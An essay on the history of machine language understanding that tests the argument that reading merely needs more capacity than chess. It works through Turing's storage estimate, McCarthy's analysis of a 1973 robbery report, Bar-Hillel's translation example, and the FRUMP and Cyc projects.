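# Could Computers Understand a Newspaper Article? How Much Data Language Needs Compared with Chess

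## The claim about chess and newspapers, and the argument from growing capacity

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. No computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions before, as *Hostages* (2026) notes, and newspapers around the world carried the result in their headlines. No computer of the time could have read one of those reports and answered ordinary questions about it. For example, in the account in Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, an engineer moved the pieces on Deep Blue's instructions, and Kasparov refused to look him in the eye when leaving the table. A reader infers at once that Kasparov was upset and that the engineer was not really his opponent. Lillian Lee, a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote in an essay for the National Research Council's *Achieving Intelligence*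 (2004) that the speech-recognition programs on sale around 2001 transcribed very well but were a long way from understanding language.

People disagree about what "understanding" means. As a working test, a computer understands an article if it can correctly answer any question a competent reader could, including questions about things the article doesn't state.

One explanation for why computers managed chess before reading is purely quantitative. Language is a larger task than chess, so computers will manage it once they have enough capacity. This capacity-growth argument has the following steps.

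1. Playing chess well needs little data.
2. Understanding text needs far more, by several orders of magnitude. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three of them make a factor of a thousand.)
3. What computers lack, when they fail at text, is capacity: room to store the data and speed to process it.
4. Capacity grows exponentially.
5. Machine understanding of text is therefore a matter of time.

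The argument has no known first author. Its parts appear separately, mostly in the work of people who were arguing about something else. Kasparov compared championship chess with reading as early as 1989, after he had beaten one of Deep Blue's predecessors, but he ranked them the other way round. He said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books in the world.

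Much of the argument's appeal comes from the arithmetic of doubling. If capacity doubles every *T* years, and a task needs *R* times the capacity now available, the wait is *T* × log₂ *R* years. Ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024, so with an illustrative doubling time of two years, a thousandfold shortfall closes in about twenty years and a millionfold shortfall in about forty. Even underestimating *R* by a factor of a thousand makes the predicted date only about twenty years too early. But the date is meaningful only if lack of capacity is what keeps computers from understanding text. If they fail for some other reason, no number of doublings will help.

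### Four quantities under one word

In the argument, "data" covers at least four amounts: the material people supply, the examples a system learns from, the information the finished system stores, and the computation all this takes, which people often include although the word fits it less naturally.

An early checkers program shows how much these can differ. Arthur Samuel began work on it at IBM around 1949, and Daphne Koller and Alan Biermann describe it in the same National Research Council volume. The program scored positions by adding up the pieces, weighted by type, and after each game it adjusted the weights according to whether it had won or lost. Samuel supplied only the rules and the scoring scheme, but the program eventually played better than he did. Its examples were its own games, and their number grew for as long as it kept playing. What it stored had to fit on a computer with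 10 kilobytes of main memory. The computation ran through the night on an IBM 701, whose operators Samuel had persuaded that he was testing the machine.

Chess is lopsided in the same way. Its rules fit on a few pages, yet Koller and Biermann put the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰, far too many for any computer to work through. So chess plainly needs little data if "data" means the rules that people must supply, but plainly not if it also includes computation.

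Stored information is measured in bits. A bit is one binary digit, a 0 or a 1, and eight bits make a byte, which in the usual coding of English holds one character. A square of a chessboard is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, six in each colour. That makes thirteen possibilities, and since four bits can distinguish sixteen, 64 × 4 = 256 bits are enough to record where every piece stands. A newspaper story of 600 words, at six characters a word including the space, takes 3,600 bytes, or about 29,000 bits. The story is about a hundred times larger than the position, or two orders of magnitude, but both are small, and storing the text of an article has never been the difficulty.

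Text used to train a system is usually measured in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A language model, which learns to predict the next token of a text, might treat "match" as one token and split "Kasparov" into two or three. By the common rule of thumb for English, 600 words come to about 800 tokens. The model has to predict every token in its training text, so the material people supply is nearly the same thing as the examples it learns from, whereas for Samuel's program the two were almost unrelated.

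A parameter is a number that a program adjusts during training. In a checkers program, one parameter might be how many ordinary pieces a king is worth. According to *Hostages*, the largest neural networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, and a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. The paper admits that its comparisons are crude, and the ratio of these two figures would mean little, because parameters measure what a system holds after training, while words measure what a person has taken in.

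### Which premises are measurements

Anyone can check the claim that chess needs little data once it is clear whether to count the rules, the recorded games, the bits in the finished program or the operations it performs.

It was harder to establish in 1997 that language needs more data than chess, because no system understood text, so nobody could count how much data one needed. There were only hints, such as Lee's report that the language models inside speech recognizers learned from tens of millions of words or more. She added that even the billions of words online lacked some perfectly reasonable phrases, which researchers call the sparse data problem. She traced it to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1957 compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. Only the first is grammatical, but presumably neither had ever occurred, so a model that only counts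 occurrences would give both a frequency of zero.

Lee reads Chomsky as saying that methods based on data will always be short of data and are therefore doomed. This is a stronger version of the premise that language needs a great deal of data, and it undermines the argument from growing capacity, because larger disks cannot end a permanent shortage. That argument works only if the amount of data required is very large but finite, and in 1997 its finiteness was a guess. Researchers can now count the data used by systems that handle text, but the count shows only how much was enough for one method, and a better method might need less.

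Past exponential growth in capacity has been measured, but its continuation is an extrapolation. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used it to forecast dates for machine intelligence. The premise is also vaguer than it looks, because cheap storage does not by itself produce more text worth storing.

The remaining premise, that capacity is what computers lack, is an assumption, and the record of growth in capacity is not evidence for or against it. The natural test is to specify in advance how much capacity the task should need, wait until computers have that much, and see what they can do, which is roughly what happened.

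### Turing's billion binary digits

Alan Turing made one of the first estimates of the storage a machine would need for conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator types questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than 10⁹ binary digits, or a billion bits. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favored the lower values because he thought the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it. He expected that in about fifty years computers with a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling machine from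 person after five minutes of questioning.

Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, had a capacity of about 165,000, enough for the bare text of five 600-word stories. A billion is about 6,000 times that, or between twelve and thirteen doublings, so his fifty years allowed about four years for each. He thought a capacity of 10⁷ was practicable with the techniques of 1950.

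Turing was not very worried about hardware. He thought engineering would probably advance enough, and that the machines might not need to be any faster, since some of their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to roughly 1.1 billion digits, almost exactly the storage he had allowed for, so he was in effect assuming that people would have to write everything the machine held. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple program modelled on a child's mind and having teachers educate it, which would in effect replace handwritten digits with examples.

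But Turing also thought capacity mattered. In the same article he argued that complaints about a machine's lack of varied behaviour are really complaints about its small storage. In a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley from about June 1951, reproduced in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he wrote that the difference between machine and brain was "largely a quantitative matter". He added that one probably needs immensely more storage than existed, and possibly more than anyone would ever have. He also allowed that the capacity might be there and people "just won't find an appropriate programme". A year earlier he had sounded surer that storage would be the easy part.

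In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray observed in *What Next?* that the typical computer had the storage Turing had asked for, a billion bits (125 megabytes), but that few people called computers intelligent. The storage had arrived on schedule. If Turing's figure was right and capacity was the only obstacle, the machines of the late 1990s should have been able to play the imitation game, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

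A defender of the argument can give up the figure of a billion bits and say that more was needed. Gray himself cited measures on which the brain stores up to 10¹⁴ bytes, with personal computers ten thousand times smaller and a million times slower. He also gave Turing's range for the brain as 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bytes, but Turing's range was in binary digits and started at 10¹⁰, so Gray's low end was too high by nearly three orders of magnitude. Today's largest networks fit this defence quite well. At sixteen bits for each parameter, a common choice, 10¹¹ parameters take 1.6 × 10¹² bits, some 1,600 times Turing's allowance. Still, nobody designed those networks to be as small as possible, so their size doesn't prove that a billion bits was too few. And if the estimate goes up every time capacity catches up with it, failures can never count against the assumption that capacity was the obstacle, and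 no observation then supports that assumption.

### Chess and language side by side

According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 20th*, Turing proposed chess as a test of machine intelligence in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. His first imitation game, in a 1948 report, used chess moves where the later one used conversation. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) suggests that he chose chess because players can exchange moves as written text, so the machine needs no body. At the end of the 1950 article, he asked whether research should begin with an abstract activity such as chess or with a machine that has good sense organs and learns English as a child does. He did not suggest that English was a larger version of chess. He did not know which starting point was better and thought that people should try both.

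After Deep Blue's victory, some commentators insisted that chess and language differ in kind. Selmer Bringsjord, who had spent years on a story-writing program called Brutus.1, argued in the Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* that writing a compelling story requires a grasp of the characters' inner lives, and therefore thinking that mixes memory and perception. He did not believe fast calculation could provide this kind of thinking, and concluded that computers would never beat human storytellers. His claim is about writing, which is a harder test than answering questions about an article, and his evidence does not justify "never". Brutus.1 could not manage revenge or unrequited love, but one program's failure at these themes is equally consistent with stories requiring something other than calculation and with the program simply knowing too little.

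Lee's diagnosis leaves the matter more open. Her example is an advertisement for "a computer that understands you like your mother". This could mean that the computer understands you as well as your mother does, that it understands you as well as it understands your mother, or that it understands that you like your mother. People settle on the intended reading without noticing the others, partly because they know what advertisements try to convince them of. Lee asked how a computer could get such information. More text and storage might be enough if the information is scattered through ordinary text, but may not be if people get it mainly from living among other people.

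The history of chess offers some support to both sides. Koller and Biermann think Deep Blue showed that sheer quantity of computation can sometimes turn into quality, since several of Kasparov's advisers accused IBM of having human players feed moves to the machine. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and it took forty. Koller and Biermann attribute the eventual success partly to growth in computing power, and partly to decades of research on how to search and evaluate positions and the years Deep Blue's designers spent building chess knowledge into the machine. They write that in the early days it was not clear how much speed or how much better search would be needed.

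## What a reader must know to understand one newspaper story

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford and one of the founders of AI research, chose a crime report from the New York Times as a target for programs meant to understand language. In *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems It Raises*, a 1976 memorandum, he tried to set out what a person knows after reading the report. He thought this had to be done before writing the programs.

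*What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* (Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss, 2021), which tests a language model on the story, dates it to 29 September 1973. Three robbers forced John J. Hug, a 61-year-old salesman in a Brooklyn furniture store, to give them $1,200. They were dissatisfied with the sum, so two of them pushed him down a freight elevator shaft, from the first floor to the basement, and the third tried to crush him with the car. Buffer springs stopped the car about 12 inches above Hug, who had flattened himself at the bottom of the pit. He was stuck for about half an hour, until a porter noticed his cries. The police took him to a hospital, which treated him for scrapes on his left arm and a spinal injury, and he went home to Queens. Robbers had held him up in the store three times before, and the last time, about a year earlier, one of them had slashed his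 right arm with a knife.

The report is about 230 words long. McCarthy followed it with 22 numbered questions and answered most of them himself.

### Questions about Mr. Hug

The easiest question is where Mr. Hug lives. McCarthy says answering it requires a literal understanding of only one sentence, the one with the address. Even that sentence begins with "He", so the reader has to work out from earlier text that "He" is Hug. Readers constantly have to work out what words refer to. In the story's first sentence, for example, "a third" refers to a robber, not a fraction. McCarthy also asks whether Hug lives in Brooklyn. He doesn't, but to answer correctly a reader must know that Queens is a different part of the city and assume that Hug has only one home.

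The robbers had the money at the end of the story, though the reporter last mentions it when Hug hands it over. Readers assume that money stays with whoever has it until something moves it, and that the robbers took it with them when they left. The reporter doesn't mention their leaving either, but readers infer it because robbers don't usually stay for half an hour while their victim shouts for help.

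McCarthy also asks whether Hug's right arm was slashed before his left was scraped. The reporter describes the scraping first, so the reader has to work out the order from the phrase "about one year ago". McCarthy then asks how long the events took, and answers more than half an hour but less than a day. He adds that Hug spent most of that time filling out forms in the hospital. The story doesn't mention forms, so McCarthy presumably inferred them from what he knew about hospitals.

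Some questions depend on physical causes. The reporter lists Hug's injuries without explaining them, and McCarthy's answer is that Hug probably got hurt when he hit the bottom of the shaft. A reader can work this out from the fact that the car stopped short of him and from knowing what a fall of one storey does to a person. The counterfactual question of what would have happened without the buffer springs is easier than it looks, because the reporter wrote that they "prevented" the car from crushing him. It is harder to work out that the car would also have crushed him if he had not flattened himself, because the reader has to picture a man standing in a pit while a car comes down to within a couple of feet of the floor.

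McCarthy also asks whether Mr. Hug wanted to be crushed. No reporter would bother to write that he didn't, because readers already know it. Such everyday facts about people and things are called common-sense knowledge. Other questions about motive have no single correct answer. McCarthy offers four reasons why the robbers might have left without killing Hug: they thought he was dead, their anger had passed, they had stayed as long as they dared, or something frightened them away. Anyone marking a program's answers would have to accept all four and perhaps others, so questions about motives are a less exact test than questions about addresses.

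Finally, a reader has to know when an answer isn't available. McCarthy asks for the robbers' names and addresses, and his answer is that the information is missing. He also asks whether the robbers told Mr. Hug their names, and the answer is no. The reporter doesn't address either question. Readers answer them differently because they know that robbers have names but hide them.

Programs can find this difficult even when they do well otherwise. Summers-Stay and colleagues put McCarthy's questions (25 by their count) to several versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the best version got 21 right. They then added questions of their own. When they asked why there was an airplane in the furniture store, the model's answer was that it was a display. Adding an instruction to point out missing information fixed these mistakes, but the model then stopped speculating on most of the counterfactual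 questions, where the researchers wanted a guess.

### From sentences to facts

McCarthy did not think AI was close to genuinely understanding such stories, so he divided the problem into four parts, all of which he considered difficult.

1. A "parser" translates the English sentences into an artificial language with a very simple grammar.
2. An "understander" turns the translated text into a set of facts about the event.
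3. A body of "general information" about the world is available in a form that a program can reason with.
4. A "problem solver" answers questions from the facts and the general information.

The questions and answers would be in the same formal language as the facts, to avoid further trouble with grammar. To answer the question about the money, the parser would translate the sentence in which Hug gives up $1,200, and the understander would record who gave what to whom. The general information would include the rule that people keep what they receive until they lose it or pass it on, so the problem solver would conclude that the robbers still had the money.

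McCarthy expected a program to add only about 20 new symbols for the story's people, groups, places and events. Choosing them takes some care. He calls the robber who worked the elevator R1 and the other two R2 and R3, but he also wants a symbol for the group, because the fact that the group robbed the store doesn't imply that each member did. If the reporter had added that one of the robbers threatened to come back, the program would need another symbol, R4, and a statement that R4 is R1, R2 or R3.

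McCarthy did not estimate how much general information there is, which one would need to know to work out how many doublings of capacity remain. Some researchers of the period wrote parts of this information by hand as scripts, which are outlines of standard kinds of event. In 1996 McCarthy wrote that the problems in his memorandum had not been solved "or even substantially reformulated", although at one doubling every two years capacity would have grown about a thousandfold by then.

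### Nobody else in the store

McCarthy's second question is who was in the store during the attempt to kill Mr. Hug. His answer is Mr. Hug and the robbers, but this doesn't follow from the text. The reporter could have added that a customer was hiding behind a wardrobe without contradicting anything in the story.

One more sentence can overturn the reader's conclusion that nobody else was there, so ordinary logic cannot produce that conclusion. In ordinary logic, if a set of statements proves a conclusion, adding more statements never undoes the proof. Logicians call this property monotonicity. McCarthy therefore argued that understanding stories requires nonmonotonic reasoning, which allows a program to withdraw a conclusion when it learns more.

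He suggested giving the program a version of Occam's razor, the principle of assuming no more things than necessary. The program would add statements to the facts of the story to form what he called its minimal completion. For example, it would add that the only people in the store during the attack were Mr. Hug and the robbers. If the story also mentioned the customer, the completion would include five people instead of four. A program could collect the basic facts roughly sentence by sentence, but it would need the whole story to work out the completion.

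Other people had suggested using probabilities. McCarthy objected that the number of unmentioned people and things is limited only by imagination, so it wasn't clear how a model could consider them all just to dismiss them as improbable. This is a good objection to a model that lists every possibility separately, but a weaker one to a model that assigns a single probability to anybody else being present. McCarthy himself thought it might make sense to use the Times's record of finding the relevant facts about robberies to estimate how likely the completion of one of its stories is to be correct.

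The minimal completion has difficulties too. McCarthy pointed out that general facts about people imply that every member of the police squad has a mother and earlier ancestors, but none of them belongs in the story. The reporter also doesn't say where the porter was before he noticed the cries, so he may have been in the building the whole time. A careful reader might answer "Mr. Hug and the robbers, and possibly the porter", but a rule that assumes as few people as possible would leave out the porter.

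McCarthy hoped Occam's razor would save him from formalizing the habits of the New York Times, but his own answer to the first question depends on them. He says Hug was probably alone when the events began, because the report would probably have mentioned it if the robbers had been waiting for him.

### The box in the pen

Even a six-word sentence can depend on facts that no dictionary contains. The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used one in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) to argue that computers could not translate as well as people. In his example, a boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking about it, because they know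 that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had argued that a reader could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers, who already know the sizes of things. He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that relied only on which words appeared near "pen" would choose the same meaning both times and get one sentence wrong.

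When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than ten. But he also said that people infer these facts when they need them and don't store them. Facts that can be inferred from a stored fact need no extra storage, so the example doesn't show that the encyclopedia is impossible. Bar-Hillel added that nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would. That supports his claim that no existing program could handle the sentence. He had much less support for his claim that no "imaginable" program could.

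Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge, addressed the same example and defended a more modest goal, automatic translation that is "reasonably idiomatic". Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur and that a whole article might contain none. But he warned against judging progress by the share of the work already done. Even if a program reduced the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, choosing among those eighty could take many times the effort of getting that far.

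How much data a program needs depends partly on how well it reasons, because it doesn't have to store facts it can infer. McCarthy had already considered which facts to store and which to infer. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), he proposed a program that would reason from statements in its memory, and his example was getting from a desk at home to the airport. Storing a separate statement that one can drive between each pair of *n* places in a county would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 statements, or 499,500 for 1,000 places. McCarthy preferred to store the location of each place, the fact that the county is drivable, and a general rule about driving, which comes to about 1,000 statements.

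In the discussion printed with the paper, Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would find the ones it needed. The airport example used 16 premises, and there are about 5 × 10⁸² ways to choose 16 statements from a million, so trying combinations blindly would be hopeless. McCarthy tentatively proposed a filing system in which the program would look first under wanting to be at the airport, then under wanting to be at any place, and then under wanting anything at all. He had not worked out the details. Without a good way of selecting facts, more storage makes the problem worse, because there are more irrelevant facts to get through.

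### Why chess is different

In chess, anyone who knows the rules, the position, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has already moved, can work out which moves are legal and whether a player is in checkmate. Further information cannot change the answer. If a complete record of the position lists no black queen, there is none on the board. Assuming that whatever isn't listed isn't there was only a reasonable guess about the furniture store, but in chess it is always correct.

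Researchers call a domain like this closed, and call a domain open if facts from outside it can always turn out to matter. Most of the kinds of questions McCarthy asked about Hug are much simpler in a closed domain. To find out what could have happened if White had not moved a knight, a program puts the knight back and continues from there. It can ignore the size of the pieces, and it doesn't have to work out whether White wants to be checkmated, because the rules define what counts as winning.

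In principle, a computer with unlimited time could find the best move in chess from the rules alone. But unlimited time would not help a program that had only the 230 words about Mr. Hug, because they don't include the fact that people dislike being crushed. The program has to get that fact from somewhere else, such as a programmer, other texts or some kind of experience. This supports the premise that reading needs more information than the rules of chess provide. It also means that extra capacity helps with reading only if the program has a source for the missing knowledge and a way to find the right piece of it.

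## Programs that read the news with knowledge written by hand

In the 1970s that knowledge usually came from a programmer. At Yale, Roger Schank and his students wrote scripts for common kinds of event and built programs that used them to interpret stories. *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (DeJong, 1979), a doctoral thesis from this group, describes FRUMP, the Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program. FRUMP took stories directly from the wire of United Press International (UPI), a news agency, and summarized each in a sentence or two. Its programmers had not seen the stories beforehand, which was unusual because most language programs of the time could handle little beyond the examples they were built for.

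FRUMP's predecessor was SAM, which Richard Cullingford described in his 1978 Yale thesis. SAM worked from a full translation of every sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, and it had to fit every event into a script. Lebowitz's *Reading with a Purpose*, an account of another Yale program, compared this with how people might read when they expect a detailed test. SAM needed a complex dictionary entry for every word it might encounter, and it failed if events departed from the script. It could take 15 minutes to process a one-paragraph story. SAM had about six scripts, and the time it took to choose one grew in proportion to their number, so it would have been far too slow with the hundreds that DeJong thought necessary.

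A computer a thousand times faster would have cut SAM's running time from a quarter of an hour to about a second. The capacity-growth argument predicts this kind of improvement, which would have been useful, but SAM would still have contained knowledge about only half a dozen kinds of event.

DeJong made FRUMP faster by having it ignore most of the text. A "sketchy script" lists only the important events in a situation and the details worth finding. The one for kidnappings includes a ransom demand, possible police involvement, payment or refusal, the victim's likely fate in either case, and a trial if the police catch the kidnappers. The details include who the kidnappers and the victim are, what the kidnappers demanded, and who received the demand. FRUMP skipped anything it couldn't interpret as one of the expected events.

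### Egypt and Bulgaria

On 5 December 1978, UPI reported that Egypt was breaking off diplomatic relations with Bulgaria. Egyptian police had raided the Bulgarian embassy in Cairo. Bulgaria had retaliated by recalling its own diplomats and ordering the Egyptian ambassador and his staff to leave within three days.

FRUMP first had to choose a script. Its dictionary gave "break" a general sense of ending a state, which FRUMP combined with the other words to represent the end of a diplomatic link between two countries. It used this representation to select the script for breaking relations. No single word in the report was enough to identify the subject, since "break" can also apply to windows and promises. DeJong did not want to list whole phrases either, because the reporter could have written "ended diplomatic ties" or "terminated formal relations".

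Following the script, FRUMP then looked for two countries and the level of their relations. It expected the first country to be the subject of the verb. The subject was "it", and this version of the program couldn't work out what pronouns referred to, so it used "Egypt", which it found shortly before the verb. It found Bulgaria after the verb. The report didn't give the level of relations, so FRUMP applied a rule that relations are between ambassadors unless the text indicates otherwise. It gave this guess a certainty of 4, compared with 10 for the names of the countries. It also inferred that if Egypt had ended relations with Bulgaria, Bulgaria no longer had relations with Egypt.

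FRUMP took about 3.5 seconds of processing time to produce the summary "The Arab Republic of Egypt ended diplomatic relations with Bulgaria." This is correct but leaves out the reason, because the script had no place for the police raid.

Expectations also helped FRUMP choose between meanings. In "Syrian soldiers fired mortars at Israeli positions", "fired" could mean that the soldiers shot the mortars, baked them in a kiln or dismissed them from their jobs. The script for fighting predicts shooting, so the program tried that meaning first. This partly answers Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. A program could use knowledge of the world to choose a meaning if somebody had written down the relevant knowledge and the program had already identified the kind of story.

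### Twenty-four hours on the wire

DeJong ran FRUMP continuously for 24 hours on 5 April 1979. Only about a third of the day's items were standard news stories that a script could cover, and FRUMP had suitable scripts for fewer than a quarter of those.

| What was on the wire | Items |
|---|---:|
| All items | 368 |
| News articles | 268 |
| Articles suited to a script | 121 |
| Articles for which FRUMP had the right script | 29 |
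| Articles it processed correctly | 11 |

FRUMP correctly processed 3 percent of all the items it received that day, or 38 percent of the stories for which it had a script. DeJong thought the day had unusually few suitable stories. Usually about half the items suited a script, and FRUMP correctly processed around 10 percent of all items, normally between 8 and 12 percent.

"Correctly" here means that FRUMP chose the right script and filled in its details, which is a much easier test than answering the questions a competent reader could answer. When the United States Surgeon General spent three hours in Havana with Cuba's health minister, FRUMP's whole summary was that the United States had met with Cuba. DeJong considered this adequate because he had designed the script for a project that tried to predict international crises by counting friendly and hostile acts between countries.

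He also listed the causes of 24 errors from the run, including stories that FRUMP ignored, misread or got partly wrong. Missing vocabulary caused 11 of them, missing scripts caused nine, and complicated syntax caused two. A badly written script and trouble recognizing the members of a group caused one each. DeJong reckoned that FRUMP would have processed twice as many stories correctly without the vocabulary problems.

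But the list understates the shortage of scripts. FRUMP had no suitable script for 92 of the 121 stories that a script could have covered, and it skipped most of these rather than producing a wrong summary that would count as an error. Without more scripts, a larger vocabulary would have helped only with the few stories it had scripts for.

### Repairs

On 26 March 1979, a bomb exploded in the Old City of Jerusalem at about the time that the leaders of Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in Washington. The news report mentioned the treaty in its first sentence to show when the bomb went off. FRUMP had a script for agreements but none for terrorist bombings, and it summarized the story as "Egypt and Israel have agreed to a treaty," which was true but wasn't what the story was about.

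DeJong's group added a script for explosions and several new words, then ran the program on the story again. The new summary was "An explosion in Jerusalem has injured several people." This still went slightly beyond the report, in which a police spokeswoman mentioned "some" casualties without giving details.

Sometimes adding a single word to FRUMP's dictionary greatly improved a summary. The program summarized a report that Arab states had pledged money to Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, as news that Amin had sent troops into Tanzania. After somebody added "pledged" to the dictionary, FRUMP reported that Arab nations had given him the money, though they had only promised it. In another case, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had told visiting American senators that his country had once tested a neutron bomb. FRUMP's only script involving bombs was for wars, so it reported that Russian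 bombers had attacked Russia. Adding a script for weapons tests fixed this error.

These repairs show that FRUMP could use new knowledge without major changes to the program. They are weaker evidence of how well it would process the next day's news, because the programmers had read the stories before deciding what to add. A fair test of the explosion script would use a bombing report the programmers had not read.

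One mistake was harder to fix. An article about a 78-year-old designer of girdles said that the arrival of pantyhose had "killed her business", and FRUMP summarized it as a report of her death. It had skipped the words between "killed" and her name because it couldn't interpret them. DeJong didn't think another script would help, because the article was about her attempts to make a comeback, which follow no standard pattern. FRUMP could have identified "business" as the object of "killed" if it had worked out the grammar of each sentence first, but he had designed it to avoid that step. He hoped that programs able to reason about people's plans would eventually solve the problem, but the existing ones weren't reliable enough.

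DeJong knew of other articles that no sketchy script could cover. A script for legislatures can predict that members will debate a bill and vote on it, but not what the bill is about, which is the most important thing in the story. His examples ranged from defence treaties to the number of rat hairs allowed in a jar of peanut butter. He was working on structures that would link a vote on a treaty to earlier reports of its signing. Editorials depend on arguments, and human-interest stories depend on whatever makes readers laugh or feel sorry for somebody. The method would also miss part of the report about Mr. Hug. With a sketchy script for robberies, which it didn't have, FRUMP might have identified the robbers, their victim and the $1,200. But the script would probably have had no place for the elevator, the subject of most of McCarthy's harder questions.

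### What FRUMP was short of

DeJong thought the largest obstacle to better results from FRUMP was the effort needed to add another four or five thousand words. The definition of a word took up very little space, he wrote, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't slow the program down. An average story took less than 20 seconds to process, while on 5 April an item arrived about every four minutes, so the computer was idle most of the time. Its main memory held 256K words of 36 bits each, or about 9.4 million bits, just under a hundredth of Turing's billion. But a larger memory wouldn't have helped unless someone wrote more definitions to put in it.

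Adding more scripts also would not have caused FRUMP the difficulty it caused SAM. FRUMP organized the events that introduce its scripts in a branching index and could follow the branches that matched the event in the text, so it did not have to try each script in turn. This is a limited answer to Bar-Hillel's question about how a machine would find the facts it needed among millions. FRUMP's method worked with 48 scripts, and DeJong argued that adding more would not slow the selection significantly.

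In his preface, DeJong complained about researchers who built a toy program and then claimed that a real one needed only more vocabulary and perhaps more knowledge of the world. Nobody had extended one of those programs far enough to make it practical. Yet he ended the thesis by writing that fixing FRUMP's own lack of scripts and vocabulary "poses no theoretical problems". He had better grounds for his claim than they did, since FRUMP already worked on stories nobody had prepared for it. But if only half the items on the news wire suited a script, FRUMP could not have read the other half even with a complete set of scripts and words.

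### Ten million facts

If scripts aren't enough, a program presumably needs much more common-sense knowledge. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, wrote that Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI project at MIT, had hoped that common sense was just a question of cataloguing 10 million facts. Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 100 bytes per fact, the catalogue would take a gigabyte, eight times Turing's billion bits, and an ordinary hard disk of the late 1990s could hold several times that.

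Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had been criticizing AI research since the 1960s, objected to counting facts at all. He thought that everyday understanding consists mostly of know-how, meaning skill in dealing with things and people, and that trying to turn all of it into explicit statements for a computer was hopeless. His brother Stuart had described how people acquire skills, and Dreyfus used chess as an example. Beginners follow rules about controlling the centre and counting pieces, while a grandmaster looks at a position and the right move comes to mind. Dreyfus saw no reason to think the grandmaster was still following the beginner's rules unconsciously. He compared the idea to supposing that cyclists who once used training wheels must now be riding with invisible ones.

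If Dreyfus was right, 10 million facts would be the wrong kind of thing to collect, and it would be pointless to ask how many doublings of capacity a computer needed to store them. His critics replied that he had only described how expertise feels, which doesn't settle what produces it. Chess gave them a better argument five years after Dreyfus wrote this, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through moves and scoring positions. A machine didn't have to play chess the way Dreyfus thought people did, and a machine might likewise answer questions about a newspaper article without understanding it as people do. Dreyfus acknowledged that nobody had proved this sort of AI impossible. He claimed only that the research had reached a dead end and that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed.

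His objection is more convincing as an explanation of why the work took so long. It is easy to write down that people don't want to be crushed, but much harder to write down how a reader sees at once that an article mentioning a killing is really about girdles. It isn't clear how many facts that would take.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project to write down common sense, first at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later at his own company, Cycorp. The project's staff wrote assertions in CycL, a language based on formal logic. Some assertions place a thing in a category, such as that Jim is a person. Others state how things are related, or give general rules that let the program draw conclusions nobody has entered.

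By the mid-1990s Cyc had about a million of these assertions, which had taken roughly 100 person-years of work. That is about 10,000 per person per year, or 40 per working day. At that rate, 10 million would take a thousand person-years, an enormous effort but one that a hundred people could finish in ten years. By a 2017 count, Cyc had about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work. On any simple count it had passed Minsky's figure, though an assertion in Cyc may not correspond to what he would have called a fact.

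Cyc's ability to handle English was much more limited. By 1999, its language software could translate "Jim set the milk on the table" into seven statements. Four identify a person, some milk, a table and an act of setting something down, and the other three state who did it, to what, and where. But the developers first had to describe how a sentence with "set" fits together, as they did for about 4,000 verbs. They had hoped to enter verbs with similar meanings in groups, but some behaved differently from the others, so they had to enter those individually.

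Translating a newspaper story is harder, because each sentence has several possible readings and the right one often depends on the rest of the story. Cyc had two of McCarthy's four parts, a great deal of general information and a way of reasoning from it, but its parser and understander were much less developed. It could often work out the answer to a question once a person had done the reading and translated the question and the relevant facts into CycL.

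Lenat expected people to write only part of Cyc's knowledge by hand. Once the program had some critical amount, it would acquire the rest by reading ordinary text, with people helping when it got stuck, and the shortage of labour would end. Cyc did not reach that point in the following decades, and people went on writing most of its rules. A defender of the approach could say that the critical amount was larger than Lenat expected, but nobody knew how large it was, so this defence has the same weakness as raising Turing's estimate.

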